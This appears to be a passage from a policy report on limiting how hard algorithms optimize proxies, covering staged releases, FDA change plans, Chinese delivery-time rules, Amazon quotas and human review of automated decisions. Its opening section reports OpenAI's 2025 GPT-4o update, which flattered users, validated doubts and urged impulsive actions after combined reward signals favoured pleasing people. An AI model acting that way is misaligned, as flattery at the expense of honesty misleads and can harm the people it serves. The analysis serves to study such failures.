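Companies can also slow a change by releasing it to a few users first, then to more, and stopping if something goes wrong. OpenAI used a short staged release for a change to ChatGPT in April 2025, and the change became one of the best-documented failures of an objective in a consumer AI product.

OpenAI released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of its GPT-4o model in less than a year. Each combined many smaller adjustments, which staff often tested separately. During training, several reward signals scored the model's answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with better use of memory and fresher data. Each of these changes had looked beneficial on its own. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's early assessment that together they weakened the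 primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

In a hypothetical example, the primary signal gives an honest answer 1 point and a flattering one 0, while two new signals each give the honest answer 0.4 points and the flattering one 1.

| Signals in use | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal only | 1.0 | 0 |
| Primary and either new signal | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Primary and both new signals | 1.8 | 2.0 |

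If a team tests each new signal separately, the honest answer scores higher both times. When the two signals are used together, the flattering answer scores higher, so training pushes the model toward flattery. This is also a reason not to limit only the number of releases, because a company with fewer release dates will pack more changes into each release.

OpenAI evaluated the combined model before launch. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty. In an A/B test, which compares a new version with the old one, a small group of users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched it.

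OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions as well as flattering people. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. It blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

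A slower rollout would have reached fewer people before Sunday, but it wouldn't necessarily have stopped the update, because the measurements from the first stage were favourable. If people enjoy flattery, their ratings will be as favourable after a month as after a week. Heeding the experts' doubts and testing for sycophancy would have helped more than extra time, although extra time would have given someone a chance to build the test.

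OpenAI was also lucky that the problem appeared quickly. Users notice absurd praise within hours. If the same update had slowly made people more dependent on the chatbot, two days of monitoring would have found nothing, and OpenAI, at its usual pace, would have released the next major update before the harm appeared.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It added sycophancy tests to its release process and planned, in some cases, an extra "alpha" phase for users who volunteer to try a model early. Volunteers may be unusually alert to faults, but they are unlikely to resemble the people most at risk from a flattering chatbot. Because these are promises about its own process, OpenAI can relax them when a competitor is about to release something.

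### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a stricter system for medical devices. A manufacturer must generally apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For software that improves with new data this could mean constant applications, so Congress in 2022 gave the agency explicit power to approve planned changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out the three parts of such a plan for devices that use AI:

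- A description of each planned change, specific enough to test.
- A protocol for developing, testing and releasing the changes, with pass marks fixed beforehand.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make any listed change that passes the plan's tests without applying again. If the manufacturer departs from the plan, the device generally becomes illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize it or seek a court order. The FDA updated its guidance in August 2025, and *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarizes it for manufacturers.

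Slides from an FDA webinar give the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allows the manufacturer to make detection faster as long as accuracy stays above a set level. A retrained version is 20% faster and statistically as accurate as before, so the manufacturer can release it. A version for use with a different dose of the imaging drug needs a new application because the plan doesn't mention doses.

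Such plans are optional and still fairly uncommon. Of the 168 devices with machine learning that the FDA authorized in 2024, 28 had one, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

Testing every update against the same fixed standard prevents small losses in accuracy from adding up. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes the plan used to revise Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the same overall accuracy standards as the original, and for subgroups of patients it had to be no worse than the previous version. Tests against a previous version usually allow a small margin. If each version may be 2 points less accurate than the last for some group, accuracy for that group could fall by 10 points over five updates, even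 though every update passed its test.

A plan for a feed might let a platform weight a reply 5 to 10 times as much as a like, as long as user satisfaction, measured by a survey agreed on beforehand, stays above a fixed level. A weight outside this range would need a new review. The platform could still change the weight daily, but the range limits how far the objective can move from a version that someone has examined. Such a limit is closer to mild optimization than a waiting period is.

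The comparison with medicine has limits. The makers of a cancer detector can check its output against confirmed diagnoses, but nobody has an equally trusted record of which posts were good for people. The FDA also had authority over medical devices before AI arrived. A U.S. regulator that had to approve changes to a feed would face the argument that ranking is protected editorial discretion, probably in a stronger form than Minnesota's bill did.

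### What a slower pace costs

A speed limit also slows repairs, which is its most serious drawback. If OpenAI had needed to wait 30 days between changes, hundreds of millions of people would have kept the flattering model for another month. Facebook took about two years to cut the heavy reshare weight it had set in 2018, and a limit would have given the company an excuse to take longer. So a workable rule has to let a company return immediately to an earlier version it has already tested. New fixes are harder to exempt, because nearly every change is a fix for something and a company will describe it that way.

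Holdout groups raise the same problem for fewer people. The Knight-Georgetown text defines them as exempt from changes to the recommender system's design and makes no exception for changes that protect users. Someone would have to decide whether teenagers in a holdout group should spend a year without a new safeguard against self-harm videos. The later rulemaking could add an exception, but this would somewhat weaken the comparison with other users.

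Users can also miss out on improvements when changes are slowed. The loss was small on Netflix, where freezing the recommender for two months reduced viewing by well under 1%. It could be much larger in medicine. The surgeons' white paper *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* warns that without well-designed change control plans, regulatory bottlenecks could delay improvements for patients.

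New companies would suffer more than established ones. A platform that has tuned its formula for ten years can manage with one change a quarter, but a start-up that needs 20 attempts to find a good one would take five years. Annual audits also cost a small company a larger share of its revenue. The DSA largely avoids this by applying Article 34 only to very large platforms, whereas the Knight-Georgetown text has no size threshold.

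Whether to wait for a trial before releasing a change depends on how much harm the bad changes do. Suppose nine changes in ten help users by 1 unit a month, the tenth harms them by h units a month, and a small trial can identify the harmful ones after six months. Waiting for the trial forgoes an average of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 units of benefit per change. Releasing every change immediately and reversing the bad ones after six months causes an average of 0.1 × 6 × h = 0.6h units of harm per change. Waiting is better only if h is more than 9. The length of the trial does not affect this threshold, because the lost benefit and the harm both grow in proportion to it. If some of the harm remains after the reversal, the threshold is lower. With these numbers, a waiting period for every change would be a mistake, but one for changes with a small chance of severe or lasting harm could be justified.

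## Limits on the targets algorithms set for workers

Most of the rules so far protect people who use a service. Delivery platforms and warehouses also use algorithms to set targets for workers, such as a time limit for each meal or a number of parcels per hour. These proxies don't measure whether workers get hurt. A rule can directly limit optimization strength by keeping the proxy but requiring the algorithm to set easier targets.

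### How delivery times get shorter

A delivery platform can use the times of earlier trips to estimate how long a new one should take. When riders hurry to meet a time limit, their faster trips become part of the data used to set later limits. The Chinese magazine Renwu investigated this in 2020, and Pekingnology's *Connecting some of the dots before Meituan sheds $60 bln in valuation* includes an English excerpt. The longest time limit for a 3-kilometre delivery fell from 60 minutes in 2016 to 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. One Shanghai rider said he rode against traffic on almost every order, saving about five minutes each time.

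Suppose a delivery takes 36 minutes for a rider who obeys every traffic law. Each year the platform sets the limit at the previous year's average time, and riders aim to arrive three minutes early to avoid a penalty. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Year | Time limit (minutes) | Average delivery (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 42 |
| 2 | 42 | 39 |
| 3 | 39 | 36 |
| 4 | 36 | 33 |
| 5 | 33 | 30 |

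A rider who obeys traffic laws arrives exactly at the time limit in the fourth year and three minutes late in the fifth. This can happen without anyone at the platform wanting riders to run red lights. Delivery times used to reflect how long the trip takes, but they now mostly reflect how much riders hurried to meet the previous limit.

If the platform removed illegal trips from its data, the limit would stop falling at 36 minutes, which still leaves no time for a slow lift. A rule that the limit can't go below 40 minutes would stop the fall sooner. Shanghai's market regulator reports in *对市十六届人大三次会议第0115号代表建议的答复* (2025), a reply to a city legislator, that delivery platforms have removed from their samples trips that were implausibly fast or involved traffic violations. Platforms can only remove trips for violations they can detect.

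### China's rule against the strictest algorithm

On 26 July 2021, seven Chinese bodies issued guidance on the treatment of delivery workers. It forbids platforms from using the "strictest algorithm" as the standard for assessing riders. Instead, platforms should set targets for the number of orders, punctuality and time online by "taking the middle" of the algorithms, and relax delivery time limits appropriately.

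The guidance gives no formula for calculating the middle. Global Times, a state newspaper, translated the phrase as taking the median, while Pekingnology interpreted it as people stepping in to stop the strictest algorithm. TechNode's *China vows to improve food delivery labor rights* (2021) noted that the guidance was not legally binding until regulations implemented it.

The two largest platforms, Meituan and Alibaba's Ele.me, pledged to comply, according to Sixth Tone. That September, Meituan disclosed that it calculated four delivery-time estimates for every order and used the longest. One came from a machine-learning model, and the others were based on city conditions, the usual time for each step, and distance. Caixin's *Meituan Offers Glimpse Into How Takeout Delivery Times Are Set* (2021) adds that Meituan was working on allowing extra time for bad weather and restaurant delays, and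 on showing customers a range of arrival times.

If the four estimates are 30, 34, 36 and 41 minutes, the strictest rule gives a rider 30 minutes, the median gives 35, and Meituan's rule, which uses the longest estimate, gives 41. But if all four estimates draw on recent trips and hurried riding has shortened each by five minutes, Meituan's rule gives 36.

Meituan later replaced fines for lateness with a points system, which it extended nationwide in 2025 (云飞 [Yun Fei], 2026, *美团推进算法治理优化*, "Meituan advances algorithm governance"). This weakens the incentive to hurry. Holmström and Milgrom's model implies that a platform should do this when it can't measure how safely people ride.

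The rule on rest seems to have loosened in practice. The 2021 guidance calls for a fatigue alert and a 20-minute pause in new orders after four hours of continuous deliveries. Shanghai's regulator wrote in *对市政协十四届二次会议第0179号提案的答复* (2024), a reply to a city advisory body, that the main platforms all applied a rest rule like this. Its May 2026 reply to a legislator, *对市十六届人大四次会议第0958号代表建议的答复* (2026), describes weaker rules. Taobao Flash Shopping, Alibaba's delivery service, reminds riders to rest after four hours but forces a 20-minute break only after eleven. Meituan sends its first reminder after eight hours and logs riders out after twelve. Caixin cites 2020 research in which 28% of delivery workers worked 12 hours a day, so Meituan's limit would leave most riders' hours unchanged.

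### Assumed speeds, minimum times and red lights

Later measures were more specific. In November 2024 Chinese authorities began a campaign urging platforms to inspect and correct algorithms that may exploit delivery workers (Xinhua, *Chinese authorities tackle algorithmic exploitation of delivery workers*, 2024). Under a recommended national standard from December 2025, platforms should assume that electric bikes average at most 15 km/h, rather than the 25 km/h that some had used. Meituan, JD and Taobao said they would adopt it voluntarily (Cheng, *New rules for food delivery sector*, 2025). At 15 km/h, a 3-kilometre ride takes 12 minutes instead of about 7. Unlike an estimate from past trips, the assumed speed doesn't rise when riders hurry.

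National guidelines published in April 2026 require platforms to hear from trade unions and worker representatives when changing how they estimate delivery times (Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026)).

A 2023 industry code in Shanghai also sets minimum delivery times of 30 minutes for trips of up to 3 kilometres and 45 minutes for longer trips of under 5. The regulator said in its 2026 reply that the main platforms follow the 30-minute rule, although no national or local law sets delivery times. The rule helps most on short trips, like one in Renwu's investigation for which a rider had 20 minutes to collect a meal and take it one kilometre. But the limit for 3 kilometres was 38 minutes in 2018, so a platform could cut that by another eight minutes and still meet the minimum.

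In July 2026, Meituan began extending riders' delivery time limits in Suzhou by the time they spend waiting at red lights. By one rider's count, a 3-kilometre trip at peak times meets six or seven red lights of 50 to 60 seconds each, which add five or six minutes (China Newsweek's *“红灯停表”，撕开了一道口子* (2026), "The red-light pause has torn an opening"). Platforms that do this detect the waiting time using live traffic-light data from the police. The practice began in Beijing in August.

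The gain has been modest so far. Between 13 August and 5 November, Meituan added an average of 45 seconds to each of 4.24 million orders in Beijing, which is less than one typical red light. The figures are Meituan's own, reported in Xinhua's *从“红灯停表”看算法向善* (2026) ("Red-light pauses and algorithms for good"). A rider told Xinhua that the clock doesn't stop at some lights, and others had not turned the feature on because it requires the platform's own navigation. Meituan had already been adding estimated waiting time since 2022, so the true gain may be smaller.

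China Newsweek warns that fixes like this can't remove the pressure if platforms keep shortening the overall time limit to match the fastest past deliveries. In the invented example, the limit falls by three minutes a year, so a 45-second allowance would offset only a quarter of one year's cut.

Data on crashes and earnings would be better evidence. Sina Online's *Delivery rider's solution* (2020) cites 117 traffic accidents involving couriers and delivery riders in Shanghai in 2017, with 9 deaths and 134 injuries. Those figures predate the reforms, and Meituan's figures cover added time rather than crashes or pay. Because cities introduced the red-light pause at different times, researchers could compare crashes per delivery between cities that introduced it earlier and those that did so later, ideally using police or hospital records rather than the platforms' own.

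### American laws on warehouse quotas

Several American states regulate warehouse quotas, mostly by requiring disclosure and protecting breaks. California's AB 701, in force since 2022, requires large warehouse employers to give workers a written description of each quota they must meet and any discipline for missing it. It also bars quotas that prevent workers from taking meal or rest breaks, using the toilet or following health and safety law. New York enacted a similar law in December 2022, and Washington, Minnesota and Oregon also have quota laws. The EU's Platform Work Directive, by contrast, includes a right to human review of certain platform decisions.

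The state laws protect breaks but don't set a maximum pace. Some Amazon packers said they had to seal 600 packages an hour, or one every six seconds, according to *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate's labour committee (HELP), then chaired by Bernie Sanders. That is 5,400 packages over nine working hours. If the employer excludes an extra 20 minutes for toilet breaks from the calculation, the total falls to 5,200, but packers still have to seal one every six seconds. A daily limit on an app similarly reduces the amount of use without changing its intensity.

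It may also be hard to show that a quota "prevents" a break. Another worker told the committee he had to average 13 seconds or less between scans, including time in the toilet. He can be away for 20 minutes of a nine-hour day, but to make up the time he has to average about 12.5 seconds for the rest of it.

An employer can disclose a relative standard, but can't tell workers in advance what pace will meet it. Amazon automatically flags the slowest 5% of workers in some roles for a disciplinary write-up. In a group of 1,000, that could mean 50 people however fast the group works. If the slowest 50 speed up enough to overtake others, those others become the slowest 5%. In October 2020 Amazon exempted workers who reached at least half of their expected rate, but the committee doesn't know whether it still does.

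California fined Amazon nearly $6 million in June 2024 over its quotas. Amazon says it has no "fixed quotas". In its response to the Senate report, it says it bases expectations on what each site's team achieves in a given week, adjusted for factors such as the season. Amazon says this proves the expectations are achievable, but the delivery ratchet works the same way. Whether expectations rise depends on where Amazon sets them. A level that nearly everyone exceeds puts little pressure on most workers, but one near the average pushes about half of them to speed up.

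A proposed federal law would go further and ban dangerous speed quotas that lead to high injury rates (*Senator Markey Statement on Senate HELP Committee Report on Working Conditions* (2024)). Enforcing it would require deciding which speeds are dangerous.

### Amazon's studies of speed and injury

In 2020, Amazon started Project Soteria to learn why injuries in its warehouses had fallen by 40% early in the pandemic. The team studied about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks and tested 42 possible factors. In some facilities, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first write-up for slow work. The risk fell by 15% for every additional 15 hours of flexible time off.

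The team recommended that Amazon extend its pandemic pause on disciplining workers for slowness and give workers more time off. Senior leaders rejected both proposals and asked for ways to reduce injuries without hurting productivity or on-time delivery. Amazon did narrow automatic write-ups from the slowest 5% of workers to the slowest 3% that October, but later widened them again.

Around 2021 a second study, Project Elderwand, looked at the lower backs of pickers, who take items from robotic shelving. It proposed an upper limit of 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift. With an hour of breaks, that is about 216 an hour. These are the rates in the committee's report:

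| Picks per hour | What the figure is |
|---|---|
| 216 | The upper limit proposed by Project Elderwand |
| 266 | The average pace that Elderwand found |
| 282 | The rate when Soteria analysed the job in 2020 |
| 341 | The rate Soteria thought possible without more injuries, if Amazon made other large changes |
| 350 to 450 | Rates that some pickers said they had to meet |

The two projects reached such different numbers partly because they addressed different questions. Elderwand's question was when the strain on the back becomes excessive. Soteria's, after its first proposals failed, was how fast people could work without raising injuries above their existing level. This approach accepts existing injuries as a baseline, so it has the same weakness as a quantilizer whose baseline is already harmful.

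Elderwand estimated that its limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1%. The average picker's workload would fall by the same percentage, from 2,398 picks to 1,940, so the team may have assumed that risk falls in proportion to picks. The study also found that each additional 100 items raised injury risk by 0.7% to 0.9%. At that rate, 458 fewer picks would reduce risk by only about 3% to 4%. The two figures may cover different injuries, but the benefit of the limit is much less certain than the 19.1% estimate implies.

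To enforce the limit, the team wanted software that would stop assigning tasks to anyone working too fast until they had taken a break. Amazon approved a small trial, mainly to look for disruption to operations, but never adopted the limit. According to the Washington Post's *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*, the committee attributed this to the possible effect on "customer experience". Amazon says it was because the trial showed the breaks were ineffective. But an Amazon witness testified that the software couldn't enforce the upper limit, so the trial can't show whether the limit would have worked. The committee points out that Amazon could also have lowered the rates it expects.

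Amazon calls Soteria inaccurate and says it never used the study. Its economists judged the methods flawed, though the committee replies that the economists' analysis came two years later and used different data. A write-up that precedes an injury report may not have caused the injury, because a worker whose back already hurts may slow down, receive the write-up and only then report the injury. A judge in Washington State heard six weeks of testimony, including criticism of Soteria, and ruled that the state had not established that Amazon's pace was hazardous. Amazon says the ruling survived an appeal.

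The company also says its recordable injury rate fell by 28% from 2019 to 2023 while deliveries became faster. It attributes the faster deliveries to keeping products closer to customers. That is plausible, but if so, delivery speed is a poor measure of how fast pickers work, and the figures don't show whether faster picking causes injuries.

### What slower work costs

If pickers did 1,940 picks per shift instead of 2,398, Amazon would need about 24% more picking shifts to move the same goods, unless it automated the work or found other savings. It could pass some of the cost on to customers or deliver more slowly. On delivery platforms, looser time limits also mean longer waits for customers. A rider in Tianjin said that riders got about 50 minutes in heavy rain for orders with a 30-minute limit, according to Xinhua's *From deadlines to rest stops* (2026). If only one platform relaxes its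 limits, it may lose customers to a faster competitor, which is a reason to set the same minimum time limit for all platforms.

Longer time limits can also hurt riders who are paid per delivery. One rider told Renwu that obeying every traffic law would halve the number of orders he could deliver in a day. A platform could also cut the fee per order to recover the cost of longer limits. In 2021 some Meituan riders went on strike over cuts to this fee (Global Voices, 2021). Under the 2021 guidance, normal work should earn at least the local minimum wage, but riders who now earn more than that could still lose income.

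Pay per delivery also limits what a longer deadline can achieve. Suppose a rider earns 5 yuan per delivery and completes one every 20 minutes when obeying the law, or every 15 minutes when running red lights. The rider makes 15 yuan an hour by obeying the law and 20 by running lights. Even if the platform abolished its deadlines, the rider would still earn a third more by running lights. To remove that advantage, the platform would have to pay about 1.67 yuan extra for each lawful delivery.

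Meituan pays some riders for waiting at red lights. In 2025 it spent 70 million yuan on nearly 1.28 million such awards, about 55 yuan each. In the example, a rider could earn that much extra in 11 hours by running red lights.

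## Decisions reserved for human judgment

A delivery platform's software may set a rider's pace and also recommend suspending the rider's account. If a rule reserves suspensions for human judgment, the software may still score the case and recommend an outcome, but a person has to decide. The rule stops the score from determining the outcome, but the system can optimize that score as strongly as before.

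How much this limits optimization depends on how often the person really decides. Suppose an insurer's software always recommends refusing a certain kind of claim, which staff working without it would refuse one time in 100. A reviewer judges a share m of these cases independently and accepts the recommendation in the rest. Then

share refused = (1 − m) + m × 0.01

If the reviewer judges one case in ten independently, the insurer refuses about 90% of these claims, or 90 times the baseline rate of 1%. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could refuse at most 10%. To keep refusals to that level, the reviewer would have to judge 91% of the cases independently. The carve-out also uses the reviewer's judgment as the baseline, so it doesn't correct any bias in that judgment.

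### What the laws require of the person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Human involvement in those cases comes after the automated decision and only on request.

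In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it harder for a company to get around the word "solely" by having an employee click "confirm" on every case. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, known as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA told OQ her score but kept the weights secret, and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

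The CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders give the score a determining role. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, OQ could not get an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not owe her one and the bank generally wouldn't know how the score worked. The court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), adds that the German court still had to decide whether national law contained a valid exception.

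Under the ruling, the score's influence on a decision matters more than whether a person is involved. But the CJEU did not specify how often a score must be followed for the ruling to apply, so it is unclear how it treats banks that follow a score 80% of the time. Banks might also follow the score because it is usually right.

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. EDRi (2026) objects that the proposal would abandon the principle that automated decisions are prohibited except in limited cases. An early compromise text between member states left the change out, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, but it is not yet law (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).

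Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly requires developers to build high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. It doesn't generally require a person to decide each case. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The developer must also help the overseer stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output.

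These duties have not started yet. They apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated this October. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the delay for Annex III is 16 months and leaves the oversight duties unchanged.

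California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or other qualified professional must make those decisions, after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and their individual circumstances. Insurers can still let software approve claims without human review, so reviewers can spend their time on decisions where a mistake would hurt the patient, although the insurer may pay for some unnecessary care.

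Under the EU's Platform Work Directive, only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. The platform must give the worker written reasons and, if the worker asks for a review, respond within two weeks. Platforms must also give the staff who oversee their algorithms the training and authority to override automated decisions, and may not punish them for doing so. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

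Rules like these are common in government too. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress that officials may depart from the software's advice, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, which the evidence doesn't support. Such policies may therefore do harm by reassuring the public about faulty software and letting agencies and vendors blame the official who signed. Spatola (2026) observes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that human review has since become the default answer to worries about government AI in the United States.

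### How often people follow the software

Experiments have found that medical experts sometimes defer to AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists and other experts first estimated the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in 38.

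The researchers put automation bias at about 7% (38 of 560 assessments). This understates how often experts give in to bad advice, because in many of those assessments the advice was right. Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them larger.

The effort needed to correct an AI also affects how well people review its output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, and also when they had a more favourable view of AI. Many review systems require such extra work, since accepting a recommendation takes one click and rejecting it means filling in a form.

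Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with little reason to care about the result. A 2025 review, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. In five of the nine, paid online workers did tasks such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts doing tasks from their own field, and the studies that did find bias in such experts found much less of it.

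Judges seem to defer least. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report a randomized trial at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. A scoring tool used a defendant's age and criminal history to recommend either cash bail or release without a deposit. The judge saw the recommendation in about half of the roughly 1,900 cases, and the researchers had it for all of them.

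| Judge's decision compared with the recommendation | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| More lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge agreed with the tool 70% of the time without seeing its advice, so deference doesn't explain most of the agreement in the last column. Seeing the recommendation changed that rate by less than six percentage points. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, finds no sign that judges use such tools as a shortcut. In one sentencing study it covers, the tool's influence shrank over time. Nearly all of this research is American and concerns a few fairly simple tools, so the findings may not apply to a clerk with a long queue.

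Advice can also influence people without persuading them. Albright studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%, apparently because judges who follow the tool take less blame if the defendant reoffends. Officials in this position have reason to follow recommendations they doubt. The Platform Work Directive addresses part of this problem by protecting staff who override the algorithm, but it can't protect them from public criticism.

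### Whether overrides improve decisions

A reviewer who often disagrees with the software doesn't necessarily improve decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in an American city who could overrule an algorithm. The judges detained 12% of the low-risk defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of the high-risk defendants it recommended detaining.

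NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) compared each judge with an algorithm at the same release rate to separate accuracy from leniency. A judge who released 70% of defendants, for example, would be compared with an algorithm that released the 70% with the lowest risk scores. On average, misconduct among the defendants judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been with the algorithm's choices. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of them made overrides that were no better than random.

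The other 10% did better, and were also fairer. They considered relevant facts the algorithm lacked, such as drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. The weaker judges reacted more to striking events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became up to 12 percentage points less likely to release unrelated defendants. The sample had only 62 judges, so the better group was about six people, but the result suggests that discretion is valuable when skilled judges exercise it.

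The Dane County trial favours the human more. Showing the judge the tool's recommendation left the error rate unchanged. On its own, the tool would have made significantly more errors than the judge in predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes, largely because it recommended cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tried replacing the judge with a large language model, which did worse too, but that was in 2024 and today's models are much stronger.

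Reserving decisions for people limits the damage from a bad proxy only if they override the software when it is wrong. An experiment by Sele and Chugunova casts doubt on whether they will. As *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) recounts, people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. A proxy's worst errors can look ordinary to someone who sees only the recommendation and a summary.

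### When a caseload turns review into a formality

Even a skilled reviewer needs time. The time available per case is

minutes per case = (reviewers × working minutes per reviewer) / cases

Suppose an insurer has 20 reviewers, each with six hours a day for reading files. Together they have 7,200 minutes. A proper review takes 10 minutes and catches 80% of wrong refusals. Software recommends the refusals, and one in ten is wrong. When there isn't time for everything, the reviewers examine as many cases as they can and click through the rest. They never overturn a correct refusal. (All the numbers are invented.)

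| Recommended refusals per day | Average minutes per case | Cases properly reviewed | Wrong refusals caught | Wrong refusals that stand | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | 20 | 360 | 29 | 7 | 8% |
| 720 | 10 | 720 | 58 | 14 | 8% |
| 1,440 | 5 | 720 | 58 | 86 | 4% |
| 7,200 | 1 | 720 | 58 | 662 | 0.8% |

The reviewers act as a check on the software up to 720 cases a day. Above that volume, they still catch 58 errors a day, so every additional wrong refusal stands. The insurer would need 200 reviewers to review all 7,200 cases properly. A person signs every refusal in all four rows, so all four would satisfy a law that requires only a signature.

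The US health insurer Cigna appears to have gone well beyond the last row. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system called PXDX, which compares each claim with a list of the tests and procedures Cigna accepts for each diagnosis. If a claim doesn't match the list, the system marks it for refusal and sends it to a company doctor. Former employees said the doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening a patient's file, and one said it took about ten seconds to do 50.

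Internal records showed that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in those two months, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed. At 10 minutes per claim, they would take her more than 20,000 hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared, which pushes reviewers toward speed.

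Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody is denied care because the review happens after treatment. Patients whose claims are rejected still get the bill. The Hospitalist reported that two members sued Cigna over the system in California in 2023.

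Appeals corrected few of these decisions. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PXDX refusal. A congressional committee examined a different group of Cigna's decisions, its Medicare Advantage plans' refusals to approve treatment in advance. Patients appealed about one in five, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded (ProPublica), so about 16% of all these refusals were overturned (0.2 × 0.8). The share that were mistaken could be much higher, but it is probably below 80% because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

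### What human decisions cost

Alan Muney, the doctor who developed Cigna's system, argues against requiring doctors to examine every refusal. He told ProPublica that this would mean hiring many more doctors, which "adds administrative expense to medicine". Former executives said an ordinary refusal can cost a few hundred dollars to process. Cigna had found it cheaper to pay for inexpensive tests than to refuse them.

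A 2014 estimate by Cigna shows how strongly this cost can restrain an insurer. Cigna was considering adding a nerve test to the PXDX list, and it expected the change to produce 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. If each refusal had required a $300 review, the reviews would have cost $5.3 million and Cigna would have had no financial reason to refuse the claims. A carve-out that requires real work therefore limits optimization even before anyone overrides a decision, because it makes small gains not worth pursuing. Some of the tests that insurers then pay for will be unnecessary, and everyone who pays premiums will bear the cost.

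Thorough review can also cause harmful delays. If the 20 reviewers in the example examined all 7,200 cases properly, they would fall behind by 6,480 a day. After one five-day week, the backlog would take them 45 working days to clear. For a patient waiting for approval of an operation, such a delay could be as harmful as a refusal.

People are also inconsistent. *Man and machine* cites studies in which asylum seekers' chances varied enormously with the judge, even though courts assigned cases at random. In bail decisions studied by Kleinberg and colleagues, judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk of misconduct almost as often as those with a 48% risk. The researchers estimated that following an algorithm instead could cut misconduct by up to 24.7%, or the jail population by up to 41.9%. These estimates come from simulations, since nobody can observe what detained people would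 have done if released. Even a model trained to copy the judges did better than they did, probably because it left out their day-to-day variation.

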